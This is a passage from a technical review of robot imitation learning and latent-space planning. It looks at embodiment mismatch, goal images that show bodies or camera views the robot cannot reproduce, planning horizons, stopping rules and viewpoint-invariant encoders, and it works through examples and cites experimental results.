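They tested this on a Franka arm putting a book into the empty part of a shelf. Of the 48 demonstrations, 43 came from the arm with all seven joints free and five from the same arm using only three, which confined it to a plane. Some demonstrations went around the books already on the shelf, which the three-joint arm could not do, and others went over them. Across 100 trials, the three-joint arm succeeded significantly more often when it learned from the weighted demonstrations than with any of three other methods. In simulations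 of simple walking and swimming bodies, the method that followed the demonstrated states most strictly did worse than a looser one, so copying an unsuitable body too closely can do harm. The evidence that the new score beats the older one is weaker, because the difference was not statistically significant for two of the four simulated bodies (p = 0.12 and 0.19).

These scores rate only the route, so a demonstration that goes round the books gets a low score even though it leaves the book exactly where the three-joint arm could have put it by going over them. The low score is correct under the path reading, but under the effect reading it discards a good goal. *To Follow or not to Follow* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2019) had already taken a more flexible approach, in which the robot selects the demonstrated states it can reach and learns to reach them. Such a robot could ignore the route round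 the books and still use the book's final position as its goal.

Cao and colleagues also assume that both bodies share one set of states, as two versions of the same arm do. A hand and a gripper share one only after somebody has chosen $T_H$ or $M$, so part of the correspondence problem has to be solved by other means before the method can be used.

Later work with people gets round this by giving them a tool shaped like the robot's hand. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, also give the demonstrator feedback. Their hand-held gripper vibrates during movements the robot could not reproduce, and a screen afterwards shows the whole movement coloured by feasibility. Fifteen people used it to show a robot how to insert a peg while staying inside the robot's workspace. Robots that learned from demonstrations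 without feedback never succeeded in 150 trials. The success rate was 66% with vibration, 78% with the screen and 90% with both, in 50 trials each. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since everyone gave demonstrations without feedback first, or from the training method, since only the robots in the feedback groups ignored the least feasible movements during training.

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate model of the robot. While the robot practises, a network learns to reconstruct the movements it has made. If the network reconstructs a demonstrated movement badly, the robot has probably never done anything like it, and the movement is given less weight in training. In one test, a simulated point had to learn from demonstrations that followed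 nearly the same path at two speeds, one above the point's limit. It succeeded in 90% of trials with the weighting and 15% without it. The same method used 30 human demonstrations, some deliberately too fast or too steeply tilted, to teach a four-legged robot with a gripper to walk up to an object and pick it up. The real robot succeeded in 70–80% of trials with the weighting and 10–20% without it, with ten trials for each figure.

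This approach can't distinguish what a robot is unable to do from what it hasn't tried yet. After 100 rounds of training, even the feasible demonstrations had an average weight of only 0.14, which rose to 0.92 after 3,000 rounds. Takebayashi and colleagues add that the weights mainly reflect the limits of the body rather than obstacles or the placement of objects, which can also make a movement impossible.

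Pace and colleagues keep infeasible movements in the training data but limit what the policy learns from them. The policy learns to turn random noise into an action step by step, and it learns from a human movement only at noise levels where a classifier can no longer tell that movement from a robot's. When a person grasps a pan from above, as the robot would, the classifier loses the distinction at low noise, so the policy can learn fine detail. When the person grasps it from the side, which the robot can't do, the distinction disappears only under heavy noise, and the policy learns little more than the rough direction. With five robot and 100 human demonstrations for each of five tasks, this raised success by 16% on average over other ways of using the human data. However, the classifier detects movements that look human, and the robot may be able to do some of these even though its five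 demonstrations didn't include them.

All the scores in this line of work rate movements from one moment to the next. A goal image contains no movement, so the scores can't be applied to it directly. So when a planner is given a photograph of a hand on a lid, nothing indicates that it can't reproduce part of the picture.

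## What a planner attempts when its body cannot reproduce the goal

A planner given a photograph of a hand on a lid as its goal runs its usual search. The search always returns the action that scores best, even if no action could reproduce the photograph.

This account rests on two premises. The first is that the planner picks the outcome whose predicted embedding is nearest the goal embedding, among those the robot can reach within a certain number of steps, called the horizon. Hara and Suzuki note that the cross-entropy method ranks candidates by this distance alone. The second premise is that the goal embedding contains an unreproducible feature, meaning something that no action of this robot can make its own images show. Human fingers are an example, and so is the view from across the table if the live camera is fixed.

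It follows that the distance can't fall to zero. What is left at the best state the robot can reach is the residual:

$$\rho = \min_{(r,\,w)\ \text{reachable}} \lVert E(I_R(r, w, c)) - E(I_H(r_g, w_g, c_g)) \rVert_2^2$$

A residual doesn't have to do any harm. That depends on how the feature's contribution to the distance changes as the robot acts.

### Features that no action affects

Suppose the encoder records the task in one set of numbers, $u$, and the unreproducible feature in another, $v$. The squared distance then splits into two parts:

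$$\lVert z - z_g \rVert_2^2 = \lVert u - u_g \rVert_2^2 + \lVert v - v_g \rVert_2^2$$

If $v$ is the same after every plan, the second part is a constant. Two plans that would have scored 4 and 9 now score 104 and 109, and the planner still picks the lower-scoring one. The size of the constant doesn't matter because the cross-entropy method uses only the ranking. The same holds for the patch-by-patch error of Mylonas and Spyropoulos and for the absolute differences in V-JEPA 2-AC. A lamp added to the table after the goal photograph was taken would therefore be harmless, provided the arm never covers it.

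This reasoning can fail with cosine distance, which ignores the lengths of the embeddings and compares only their directions. Suppose the first two numbers of an embedding describe the object and the third describes the lamp. The goal embedding is $(1, 0, 0)$. Plan A leads to $(1, 0, 2)$, which matches the goal exactly on the object, and plan B leads to $(2, 1, 2)$. The squared distance to the goal is 4 for A and 6 for B, so a planner using it prefers A. But the cosine similarity, where higher is better, is $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$ for A and $2/3 = 0.67$ for B, so a planner using cosine distance prefers B. Without the lamp, the similarities would be 1 for A and 0.89 for B, and it would prefer A. The lamp adds the same amount to both embeddings, but it changes the direction of A's more because A's is shorter.

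It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) compared cosine with squared Euclidean distance in 421 matched settings. For four of five encoders, both measures ranked actions reliably for goals up to equally far ahead. For the fifth, squared distance became unreliable at nearer goals than cosine distance did. The robot and camera matched the goal in these tests, so the results don't show the effect of a constant mismatch.

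A more serious problem arises when the feature and the task share the same numbers. Suppose one number records the cup's position, at one unit per centimetre, and a human hand in the picture raises that number by 3 and a second number by 4. The robot's gripper raises neither. With the cup in the right place, the squared distance is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. With the cup 3 cm too far along, it is only 16, so that is where the planner will put it. More generally, if an embedding is the sum of a part that depends on the object's position $x$ and a part that depends on the body, the distance is

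$$\lVert A(x - x_g) - \delta \rVert_2^2$$

where the matrix $A$ turns a displacement of the object into a change in the embedding, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two bodies' contributions. The part of $\delta$ that points in a direction the object's position also uses moves the planner's target. Only the part at right angles to all such directions adds a harmless constant.

Measurements in *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) suggest that real embeddings overlap in this way. The paper tested LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels, on Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher must bring a T-shaped block to a goal pose. Copying only the block's pose from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the mean squared latent distance between the two scenes, and copying only the pusher's position reproduced 44%. If the embedding stored the block and the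 pusher in separate numbers, the shares would add up to 100%, but they add up to 143%.

### Retract or push

The robot's arm is rarely a constant, because almost every action changes where it appears in the image. Suppose the user moves an object by hand and steps back before taking the goal image, so the image shows the object in its new place and no arm. Let the embedding be two numbers. The first is 0 when the object is in its old place and 1 when it is in the new one. The second is 0 when no arm is in view and $w$ when the arm is, where $w$ is the weight the encoder gives the arm. The goal embedding is then $(1, 0)$.

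| Plan | Final embedding | Squared distance | At $w = 0.5$ | At $w = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still, arm in view | $(0, w)$ | $1 + w^2$ | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Retract the arm | $(0, 0)$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Push the object | $(1, w)$ | $w^2$ | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Push, then retract | $(1, 0)$ | $0$ | 0 | 0 |

If the planner can look only far enough ahead to retract the arm or push the object, but not both, its choice depends on whether $w$ is above or below 1. At $w = 0.5$ it pushes the object. At $w = 1.5$ it retracts the arm and leaves the object where it was, because an image with the object in the wrong place and no arm is closer to the goal image than one with the object in the right place and the arm in view. A better world model wouldn't change this, since the predictions here are already perfect.

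When the goal image shows a human hand, the robot can't match the patches that contain it, but its actions still affect the size of the mismatch. It can cover those patches with its gripper or leave the table showing. If the encoder represents a hand as more similar to a gripper than to a bare table, putting the gripper where the hand was reduces the mismatch in those patches, whether or not the object comes with it. If the bare table is more similar, keeping the gripper away reduces it instead.

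### How far ahead the planner looks

Only a planner whose horizon covers both movements can find the plan that ends at distance 0, which is to push and then retract. At $w = 0.5$, a planner with a shorter horizon can still reach 0 by replanning. The robot pushes first and takes a new live image. Retracting would now lower the distance from 0.25 to 0, so the robot retracts. At $w = 1.5$, replanning doesn't help. Once the arm is out of the picture, the distance is 1, and any plan that brings the arm back without time to withdraw it ends at 2.25 or more. The robot therefore stays where it is, however often it replans.

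Some planners sum the distance over every step of a plan instead of using only the final distance, and they need an even longer horizon. At $w = 1.5$, each step adds 1 to the total if the robot has retracted, and up to 3.25 if it is still pushing. A three-step push can add almost 10 before the distance drops to zero, so pushing may not give a lower total than retracting unless the horizon is at least about ten steps.

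Alrasheed and colleagues measured how much the planning horizon matters on 16 tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark for a robot arm. In one experiment they replaced the world model with the simulator, so every prediction was exact, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand, gripper opening and object from their target values. The planner looked five control steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away and in 41% when it was 20 steps away. The experiment had no encoder or prediction error, so the likely cause of the drop is that the score favours getting closer immediately. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that progress often requires a detour that first increases the distance, such as moving the gripper into position before a grasp. Keeping the arm in view long enough to push an object is the same kind of detour.

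The planner then used a learned world model, with an image of the completed task from the same episode as the goal. It succeeded 30% of the time with a five-step horizon. With a 30-step horizon, it succeeded 47% of the time using the same amount of computation and 52% using six times as much. Adding intermediate goals five steps ahead, taken from an expert's run of the same episode, raised success with the five-step horizon to 76%. A predictor 81 times larger did not let the planner handle more distant goals.

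A longer horizon helped less when the goal image came from a different run of the task, in which the objects could be in other places. Success rose by about 7 points, from 25% to 32%, instead of by 21, and it fell on five of the 16 tasks. Some of these goal images probably contained features that no action could reproduce, such as a door frame in a different position. They may also have shown the movable object in the wrong place, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. A longer horizon makes the planner better at finding the state nearest the goal embedding, which helps only if the user wants that state.

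Planning further ahead also makes little difference unless the horizon reaches the goal. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) ran LeWorldModel on a maze with goals 200 steps away. It succeeded in 13% of episodes when planning 25 steps ahead and 12% when planning 50. V-JEPA 2-AC planned one action ahead on real arms, so it could not have found a plan to push and then retract.

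### Robot-Aware Control

The clearest experiments on goal images without the robot's arm come from pixel-based work on visual foresight. Robot-Aware Control, the method introduced in *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), was designed to let a robot use a prediction model trained on a different robot. A robot's joint angles and shape are usually known very precisely. If the camera's position is also known, the robot can calculate which pixels of the live image show its body. The method blacks out those pixels and treats the robot and the rest of the world separately in both the prediction and the cost function.

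A formula supplied with the robot computes its next pose $r'$ from its current pose and the action. A network then predicts the rest of the next image from the current image with the robot blacked out, the two poses and the action. Its training counts only errors outside the robot's outline. The same network can be used with a new robot by replacing the formula and the outline.

The cost of a plan also has two parts:

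$$C = \lambda \lVert \hat{r} - r_g \rVert + \lVert \hat{o}_w - o_{w,g} \rVert$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the predicted position of the robot's hand, $r_g$ is its goal position, and $\hat{o}_w$ and $o_{w,g}$ are the predicted image and the goal image with the robot's pixels left out. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the hand's position matters. Hu and colleagues set it to 0 for pushing, so only the objects counted. For picking and placing, they gave the planner three goals in order and chose $\lambda$ so that the two parts counted about equally. With the hand's position alone, the robot placed its arm correctly and ignored the block.

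The network was trained on about 1,800 videos of a WidowX200, a cheap arm with five joints, and then run on a Franka arm without any training on Franka images. The Franka had to push a toy bear or a toy watermelon in one of three directions, five times each, and a push succeeded if the object ended within 5 cm of its goal. The goal images showed the object at its goal position, with no robot. In simulation, a model trained on the WidowX200 controlled a Fetch arm. The table gives successes out of all trials.

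| Prediction model | Cost | Push, simulated Fetch | Pick and place, simulated Fetch | Push, real Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pixel | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Robot-aware | Pixel | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Ordinary | Split | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 30 |
| Robot-aware | Split | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 22 of 30 |
| Ordinary, trained on several robots | Pixel | not tested | not tested | 11 of 30 |
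| Robot-aware, trained on several robots | Split | not tested | not tested | 27 of 30 |

(The paper prints 22 of 30 as 71%, but it is 73%.)

For models trained on one robot, better prediction made no difference as long as the planner used the pixel cost. Changing only the cost produced some successes even with the ordinary model, which tended to draw the WidowX over the new robot in its predicted images. Planners with the pixel cost tended to pull the arm back into its base, as in the example, because the cost penalised the arm for differing from the empty background in the goal image. Ebert and colleagues used goal images that did contain the arm, and their planner matched the arm and ignored the objects.

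To test the cost by itself, Hu and colleagues gave the planner the simulator's exact predictions. The Fetch arm had five actions to move an object 10 cm, and this time the object had to end up within 1 cm of the goal. Over 100 pushes, the planner succeeded 95% of the time with the split cost and 16% with the pixel cost. It did worse with the pixel cost mostly because it again moved the robot out of the scene.

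The pixel cost doesn't always drive the arm away, though. When the WidowX200 was also the robot under test in simulation, the ordinary planner succeeded in 86 of 100 pushes and 9 of 20 pick-and-place trials, against 92 and 11 for the robot-aware planner. Hu and colleagues describe the set-up as the same apart from the robot, so these goal images presumably showed no arm either. When another network first redrew the Fetch's live images to look like the WidowX200, the ordinary planner succeeded in 12 of 20 pushes but no pick-and-place trials. A likely reason is that the WidowX200 is smaller and covers fewer pixels, which means a lower $w$ in the example.

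In a further test, Hu and colleagues trained on other robots and then on about 400 videos of the WidowX200. The robot-aware system succeeded in 40 of 50 real pushes, and an ordinary system succeeded in 4 of 50. They attribute the ordinary system's low score to poor prediction of every object except the largest, so the result is weaker evidence about the planner's cost function.

The experiment closest to a user's photograph has only five goal images. People pushed an object by hand while a camera recorded them, and the last frame of each recording, with the human arm still in view, became the goal. Someone then outlined the arm by hand so that the split cost could leave it out. The planner with the split cost reached all five goals, and the same planner with the pixel cost reached none. (A later section covers methods that replace the human in the picture instead of leaving the area out.)

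Because the method ignores the robot's pixels, an object hidden behind the gripper adds nothing to the distance, so a planner could improve its score by covering a misplaced object. Hu and colleagues say that this did not happen much in practice, but adding a second camera raised the robot-aware system's pick-and-place successes from 8 to 14 out of 20. The method also requires knowing exactly where the live camera is. It can't help with a goal image from another camera, because it compares pixels at the same position in both images.

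### Whether learned embeddings leave the body out

Current planners compare embeddings, and a good encoder could leave out details such as the colour and outline of an arm. However, *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the encoders in common use keep too much. They learn from broad collections of images and record textures, lighting and background that are irrelevant to control. The paper's method compresses the embedding and ties part of it to the robot's own joint readings. This may well remove the colour of the walls, but it deliberately keeps the pose of the arm.

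Sakib and colleagues measured how much the arm's position affects the cost used by JEPA-WM, a planner that compares embeddings. They positioned the arm and the object independently in nine Meta-World tasks. The cost was 2.6 to 14 times as high when only the hand was 5 cm out of place as when only the object was out of place, by just enough to fail the task. They found the same bias toward the arm with raw pixels and with four widely used encoders (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2). The embeddings still contained the object's position, since a linear formula could recover it, but it had little effect on the distance between embeddings.

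These ratios don't give a value for $w$ in the example, because an arm leaving the picture changes the image more than a hand moving 5 cm, and an object far from its target adds more to the planner's objective than one just off target. But they do show that replacing pixels with embeddings is not enough to remove the weight on the arm.

With the simulator's exact predictions, the planner solved none of 72 episodes when it aimed at the final goal image. It solved 65 when it used the same cost but aimed at a frame 20 steps ahead in a recording of the task. The arm still dominated the distance, but matching the recorded arm step by step also moved the object. Sakib and colleagues treat this as an upper bound rather than a usable controller, since it needs a recording of the exact task. It also works only if the robot can match the arm in the recording.

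The bias can reverse depending on the encoder and the scene. *Spoofing the Latent State* reports that on Push-T, the block's position influences LeWorldModel's embedding about three to four times as much as the pusher's, relative to the accuracy the task requires. Yet Sakib and colleagues found that the same model often put the pusher in place and left the block behind. When the goal was 150 steps away, the embedding distance to the goal correctly ranked moves by the block's true progress only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both findings may hold because, according to *Spoofing the Latent State*, the effect of moving the block levels off at 16 to 32 pixels. The block therefore counts heavily when it is nearly in place, but a block farther away adds about the same amount to the embedding distance wherever it is.

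*Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) shows that an arbitrary arm pose in the goal can lower success. It uses point clouds, which are sets of measured 3D points, instead of images, and a small network turns a wanted object position into a goal embedding. In a cube task that let the arm end anywhere, success fell by up to 10 percentage points if the network couldn't also use the robot's current state. In three tasks whose targets fixed the position of everything that moves, leaving out the current state made no difference for the best version of the network.

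All these tests used goals that the robot's own body could match. *Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested goals from a different body. A Franka arm planned with V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to the encoder described earlier, towards a series of embeddings from a recording of another robot, which was a Sawyer arm in simulation and a UR5e arm in the laboratory. When the recording showed a Franka instead, average success was 34%, 55% and 42% in the three groups of simulated tasks and 55%, 58% and 28% in the three groups of real tasks. When it showed the other robot, the planner failed on all 11 simulated and all 6 real tasks.

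This is strong evidence that a current encoder doesn't ignore the body, but it doesn't show how the planner fails. The tables have dashes in place of numbers for these runs, and He and colleagues don't say whether the arm retracted, froze or went to the wrong place. In simulation, they made matching recordings by replaying the same hand path on both arms, so the goals probably differed little except in the robot. The real recordings of the two arms were made independently, so they could differ in more ways.

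For planners that compare embeddings, there is evidence that the arm can outweigh the object, and that planning can fail when the goal image shows another robot. The evidence that the arm moves out of view when the goal image has no arm in it, and that a cost treating the robot separately can solve the problem, comes only from experiments with pixel costs. The arithmetic in the example applies to any squared distance, but none of these studies measured $w$ for a latent planner whose goal image lacks the arm.

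### Knowing when to stop

A robot also has to decide when it has finished, and most experiments avoid this problem. Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC a fixed number of steps for each goal image. Alrasheed and colleagues ended each episode when the robot ran out of steps or the simulator reported success, a signal that a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

A planner can stop once the latent distance to the goal falls below a threshold $\varepsilon$. He et al. use this rule to move from one intermediate goal to the next. The rule works when the robot can match the goal. But if the closest match its body allows still leaves a distance larger than $\varepsilon$, the planner will never stop or move on, and the robot will keep acting after the job is done and may undo it.

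Raising the threshold above the residual requires knowing the residual, which changes with the photograph and the scene. In the earlier example of the cup and the hand, the distance is 25 with the cup in the right place and 16 with the cup 3 cm too far along. With a threshold of 20, the robot would pass the correct position and stop at a wrong one.

The robot could instead stop when the distance no longer improves, but it could then stop at the same distance whether or not it had moved the object into place. At $w = 1.5$, the robot that has pulled its arm out of the picture sees no further improvement, so it would stop at a distance of 1 with the object still in its old place. At $w = 1$, a robot that had pushed the object into place but couldn't get its arm out of view would also stop at a distance of 1.

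Even with a matching body, a planner's calculated distance to the goal can be a poor guide to how much is left to do. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) measured how closely this distance followed the real distance between a robot's hand and its target for several arm planners. The link was weaker for planners that compare patches than for the paper's own method, even when the patch planners used actual camera images instead of predictions, so errors in the world model can't be the whole explanation. These planners needed the target's true position to guide them until the hand was within 30 cm of it.

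A large distance to the goal image could mean that the goal camera was somewhere else, that the goal shows a different body, that the robot hasn't done the job, or that the measure is unreliable at that range. Comparing images patch by patch shows where they differ, which isn't possible when the encoder turns the whole image into a single vector. Hu and colleagues mapped the error for pixels and found it concentrated on the arm. A mismatch confined to the arm suggests a different body, while one spread over the walls and table edges suggests a different camera.

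## Representations trained to ignore the camera

The latent distance can mislead a robot when the goal image and the live image come from different cameras. One remedy is an encoder that gives images of the same scene the same embedding from any viewpoint. Such an embedding is viewpoint-invariant, meaning that $E(I(r, w, c))$ depends on the robot's pose $r$ and the state of the world $w$, but not on the camera $c$. For example, the robot's live image of a mug at the far left corner of the table would have about the same embedding as a photograph of the same scene taken from the opposite side.

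Training such an encoder doesn't require labeled images. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) trained one using video from two cameras that recorded the same event at the same time.

### Same moment, different camera

In the main example, people pour drinks. One phone films from the position of the person pouring, a second person moves around filming with another phone, and an app synchronises the two recordings. Each training step uses three frames.

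1. The anchor is a frame from one phone.
2. The positive is the frame that the other phone recorded at the same instant.
3. The negative is a frame from a slightly different moment of the same event.

The training adjusts the network $f$ until the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative, with some room to spare:

$$\lVert f(x^a) - f(x^p) \rVert_2^2 + m < \lVert f(x^a) - f(x^n) \rVert_2^2$$

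The margin $m$ was 0.2. The triplet loss is the amount by which the inequality fails, or zero if the inequality holds.

Suppose an untrained network turns each frame into two numbers. The first rises with the amount of liquid in the cup, and the second depends on the camera angle. With the cup half full, the first phone's frame gives $(0.5, 0)$ and the second phone's gives $(0.5, 0.8)$. A moment later the cup is slightly fuller, and the first phone's frame gives $(0.6, 0)$. The squared distance is 0.64 to the positive and 0.01 to the negative. The inequality requires $0.84 < 0.01$, so the loss is 0.83.

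The network can lower the loss by shrinking the number that depends on the camera and stretching the one that depends on the liquid. If it divides the camera number by eight and multiplies the liquid number by five, the three frames become $(2.5, 0)$, $(2.5, 0.1)$ and $(3.0, 0)$. The squared distances are then 0.01 and 0.25. Adding the margin of 0.2 to the first gives 0.21, which is less than 0.25, so this triplet no longer changes the network.

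Giving every image the same embedding doesn't satisfy the inequality, because $0 + 0.2 < 0$ is false. The network has to encode something that differs between the two moments but is the same from both cameras. Encoding the moving phone's position doesn't help, even though it changes between moments, because the other phone films from a different position.

The loss doesn't reward the network for representing an object that stays still throughout a clip. Because all three frames come from the same event, it also doesn't require the network to distinguish one cup from another, or one person's arm from another's. That may be part of why the network can match different cups and hands without labels showing which ones correspond. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that objects with a similar function end up close together in the representation because they also share some visual features.

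### What the pouring network recorded

The training set consisted of 133 recordings of about five seconds each, 11 minutes in all. The network started from one already trained to classify photographs and produced embeddings of 32 numbers. To test it, the researchers took each frame of one pouring video and found the frame of another video with the nearest embedding. The alignment error is how far that frame is from the correct one, relative to the length of the segment. They also checked whether the nearest frame matched the original frame on particular details, such as whether the hand was touching the container.

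| Encoder | Alignment error | Wrong about hand contact | Wrong about liquid in the receiving cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of frame | 28.1% | 49.9% | 48.4% |
| Photograph classifier | 29.8% | 47.4% | 49.2% |
| Trained to judge the order of frames | 22.8% | 17.2% | 28.0% |
| Time-contrastive, one camera | 25.8% | 12.6% | 31.9% |
| Time-contrastive, two cameras | 18.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% |

The one-camera version uses a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor as its positive, so its loss does not directly train it to ignore the viewpoint. Adding the second camera helped with alignment and with detecting hand contact, but made almost no difference to detecting whether the receiving cup contained liquid. This is a drawback for goal images, because a user who photographs a full cup cares about the liquid, not the hand.

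### Learning to pour from one video

The researchers then used the embedding as a reward. Let $v_t$ be the embedding of frame $t$ of a human video and $w_t$ the embedding of the robot's live image at the same point in its own attempt. The reward is

$$R(v_t, w_t) = -\alpha \lVert w_t - v_t \rVert_2^2 - \beta \sqrt{\gamma + \lVert w_t - v_t \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The first term changes steeply when the embeddings are far apart, which speeds up early learning. The second keeps a nearly constant slope until they are very close, so the robot still has a reason to improve when it has almost succeeded. Because frame $t$ is compared with frame $t$, the robot also has to keep pace with the person.

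A seven-joint KUKA arm used one video of a person pouring liquid to learn to pour beads. It updated its policy after every ten attempts and poured consistently after about ten of these cycles, or 100 attempts. With a different human video, it needed 20 cycles. The arm did not learn the task with either the one-camera network or the network trained on frame order, although both networks were trained on the same footage.

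This is one of the few tests in which a real robot arm followed a goal that was filmed by another camera and showed another body. But two conditions limit how far the result applies to a new user's photograph. First, the training footage included about 20 minutes of robot arms handling cups, alongside 40 minutes of people. The robot clips didn't have to show successful pouring, but Sermanet and colleagues found them important for matching human and robot pouring, so an encoder trained only on people might not have matched the two. Second, the researchers trained a separate network for each task, and expected that one network for many tasks might need far more data.

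Another of these networks was used to make a robot copy a person's posture. It learned from about two hours of people imitating a robot and three hours of a Fetch robot making random movements, each filmed by three cameras. A small decoder then learned to predict the robot's joint positions from the embedding of a picture of the robot. Given the embedding of a picture of a person, the decoder produced joint positions for the robot to adopt, though nobody had supplied a rule linking human joints to robot joints. When the person crouched by bending hips, knees and ankles, the robot lowered its torso with a single sliding joint.

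The measured improvement is less striking than the crouch. The average error in matching a person's pose was 32.1% of each joint's range, compared with 42.4% for random positions and 38.8% for a network trained only on the robot's pictures of itself. Adding labels from people who tried to match the robot's pose reduced the error to 29.5%. An error of zero isn't possible because different people copy the same robot pose differently. With cameras at 30, 90 and 150 degrees instead of the 0, 60 and 120 used in training, the error rose, but not sharply.

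Without human labels, the network predicted one joint movement, the sideways swing of the shoulder, worse than chance. The researchers don't explain why, but it may be because an arm swinging about a vertical axis looks a little like a camera moving round the person, and the training taught the network to ignore camera movement.

### Does a planner need to know where the camera is?

A general objection is that an encoder that discards everything that changes with the camera might also discard information the robot needs. To push a mug, for example, a robot needs the direction to the mug, which in an image depends on the camera's position.

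Invariance doesn't strictly require this. An embedding could record that the mug is 40 cm in front of the robot's base and 20 cm to the left, which is true from any camera and is what a planner needs. An embedding that records only that the mug is 20 cm from the plate is equally invariant, but it doesn't indicate which way to push. Either embedding can satisfy the triplet loss, as long as its values change enough between moments. The pouring robot could manage with the second kind because it found the right movements by trial and error, whereas a planner has to predict the result of each movement beforehand.

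To produce the first kind of embedding, the network must either infer the camera's position relative to the robot from the image or receive it as an input. V-JEPA 2-AC did neither reliably, which is why its actions rotated as its camera moved around the table. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports a related problem for world models trained on ordinary video. Because this video has no recorded commands, the models learn their own codes for what changed between two frames, and these codes are relative to the camera. A robot's command alone may not be enough to choose the right code, because the same command needs a different code when the camera is in a different position.

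Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*. Their model predicts both the next camera image and the robot's next actions. To find out which predictions should match across viewpoints, they rendered the same simulated moment from two cameras and penalised the model for differences between its predictions.

The predicted images should not, because two cameras really will see different things. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the true future images and $D_1$ and $D_2$ the predictions. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the model minimises

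$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert D_1 - u_1 \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert D_2 - u_2 \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert D_1 - D_2 \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$D_1 - D_2 = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{1 + 4\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 2$, only a ninth of the true difference between the views remains, and each prediction moves towards a blurred average of the two. A small network trained on artificial data kept 0.116 of the difference, close to the expected ninth (0.111). The full model also began to produce ghosted images. The researchers didn't measure how often a robot succeeds with this version, so the evidence of harm is limited to its predictions.

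The actions should agree across cameras, because the commands are in coordinates fixed to the robot's base and so don't depend on which camera is watching. Huang and colleagues penalised disagreement only on the camera-independent outputs, which include the actions. With the camera swung further round than in any training image, success rose to 76.0%, from 63.8% for a control model trained on the same image pairs without the penalty. A second training run gave a gain of 15.5 points. There was no gain for new angles that lay between trained ones. At the extreme angles, success rose by 40.8 points on one group of tasks and fell by 11.6 on another, perhaps because agreement helps the hand go to the right place but doesn't help with the fine details of a grasp.

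These tests were simulated. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), from the same group, tested the penalty on a real robot. The penalty did not help with cameras seen in training (79 successes in 90 trials, against 80 without it). On the hardest combination of task and new camera, it raised successes from 0 to 4 out of 10.

The objection therefore applies to models that have to predict images, but not to invariance in general. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) likewise argues that control doesn't require the whole scene to look the same from every angle, and makes only the representation of the change between two images invariant. For a planner, a sensible target would be an embedding in robot coordinates, with a predictor that never has to generate the camera's view. Training views alone won't guarantee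 that the network learns such coordinates, especially if the robot's base is out of sight.

### Telling the network where the camera is

The alternative is to supply the camera's position. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, attach six numbers to every pixel, describing the line through space along which the camera sees it. If $d$ is the line's direction and $p$ is the camera's position, the numbers are

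$$(d,\; p \times d)$$

Any point $p$ on the line gives the same $p \times d$, because moving $p$ along the line's direction $d$ doesn't change the cross product. When $d$ has length 1, the length of $p \times d$ is the line's distance from the origin. The full set of lines is called a ray map, and it changes whenever the camera moves, even if the image looks similar.

The experiments covered three kinds of policy on six simulated tasks, with cameras spread over half a circle and no camera on the wrist. The ray map raised the average success rate in all 18 combinations of policy and task. On the easiest task, lifting a block, ACT rose from 33.6% to 60.6%, Diffusion Policy from 29.1% to 51.1% and SmolVLA from 19.6% to 54.4%. Some other gains were under 2 percentage points. Giving the policy the camera's position as a single block of numbers, rather than pixel by pixel, had no visible benefit.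 On a real UR5 arm, with 21 trials per setting, the ray map improved both policies tested on all three tasks.

The experiments also showed that a policy without this information can infer the camera's position from the table and floor if the robot always stands at the same place on the table. When Jiang and colleagues moved the robot relative to the table and the table relative to the floor, ACT without the ray map did worse on every task, and adding the ray map helped more than in the other conditions. A laboratory test with a fixed background can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

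In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) argue that the policy needs to know where the things in the image are relative to the robot, and doubt that the camera's position is the right thing to supply. Their system uses depth measurements to calculate the 3D position of each image patch in the robot's coordinates, and the network uses these positions to relate patches, gripper and planned actions. A mug's patch then has the same position relative to the gripper wherever the camera is.

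| What the policy receives about geometry | Average score, cameras placed at random |
|---|---|
| Position of each patch in the image only | 44.1 |
| Ray maps | 43.4 |
| Image redrawn from fixed viewpoints | 48.9 |
| Position of each patch relative to the robot | 63.5 |

The scores average two success rates and a measure of how far the robot opened a cabinet. Ray maps did not improve the scores in this comparison, which conflicts with the earlier results. Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Nakura and colleagues also gave the policies the robot's own joint or hand readings, and they reported the best version of each policy from training, while Jiang and colleagues averaged the results of the last ten versions. The benefit of ray maps seems to depend on the rest of the system.

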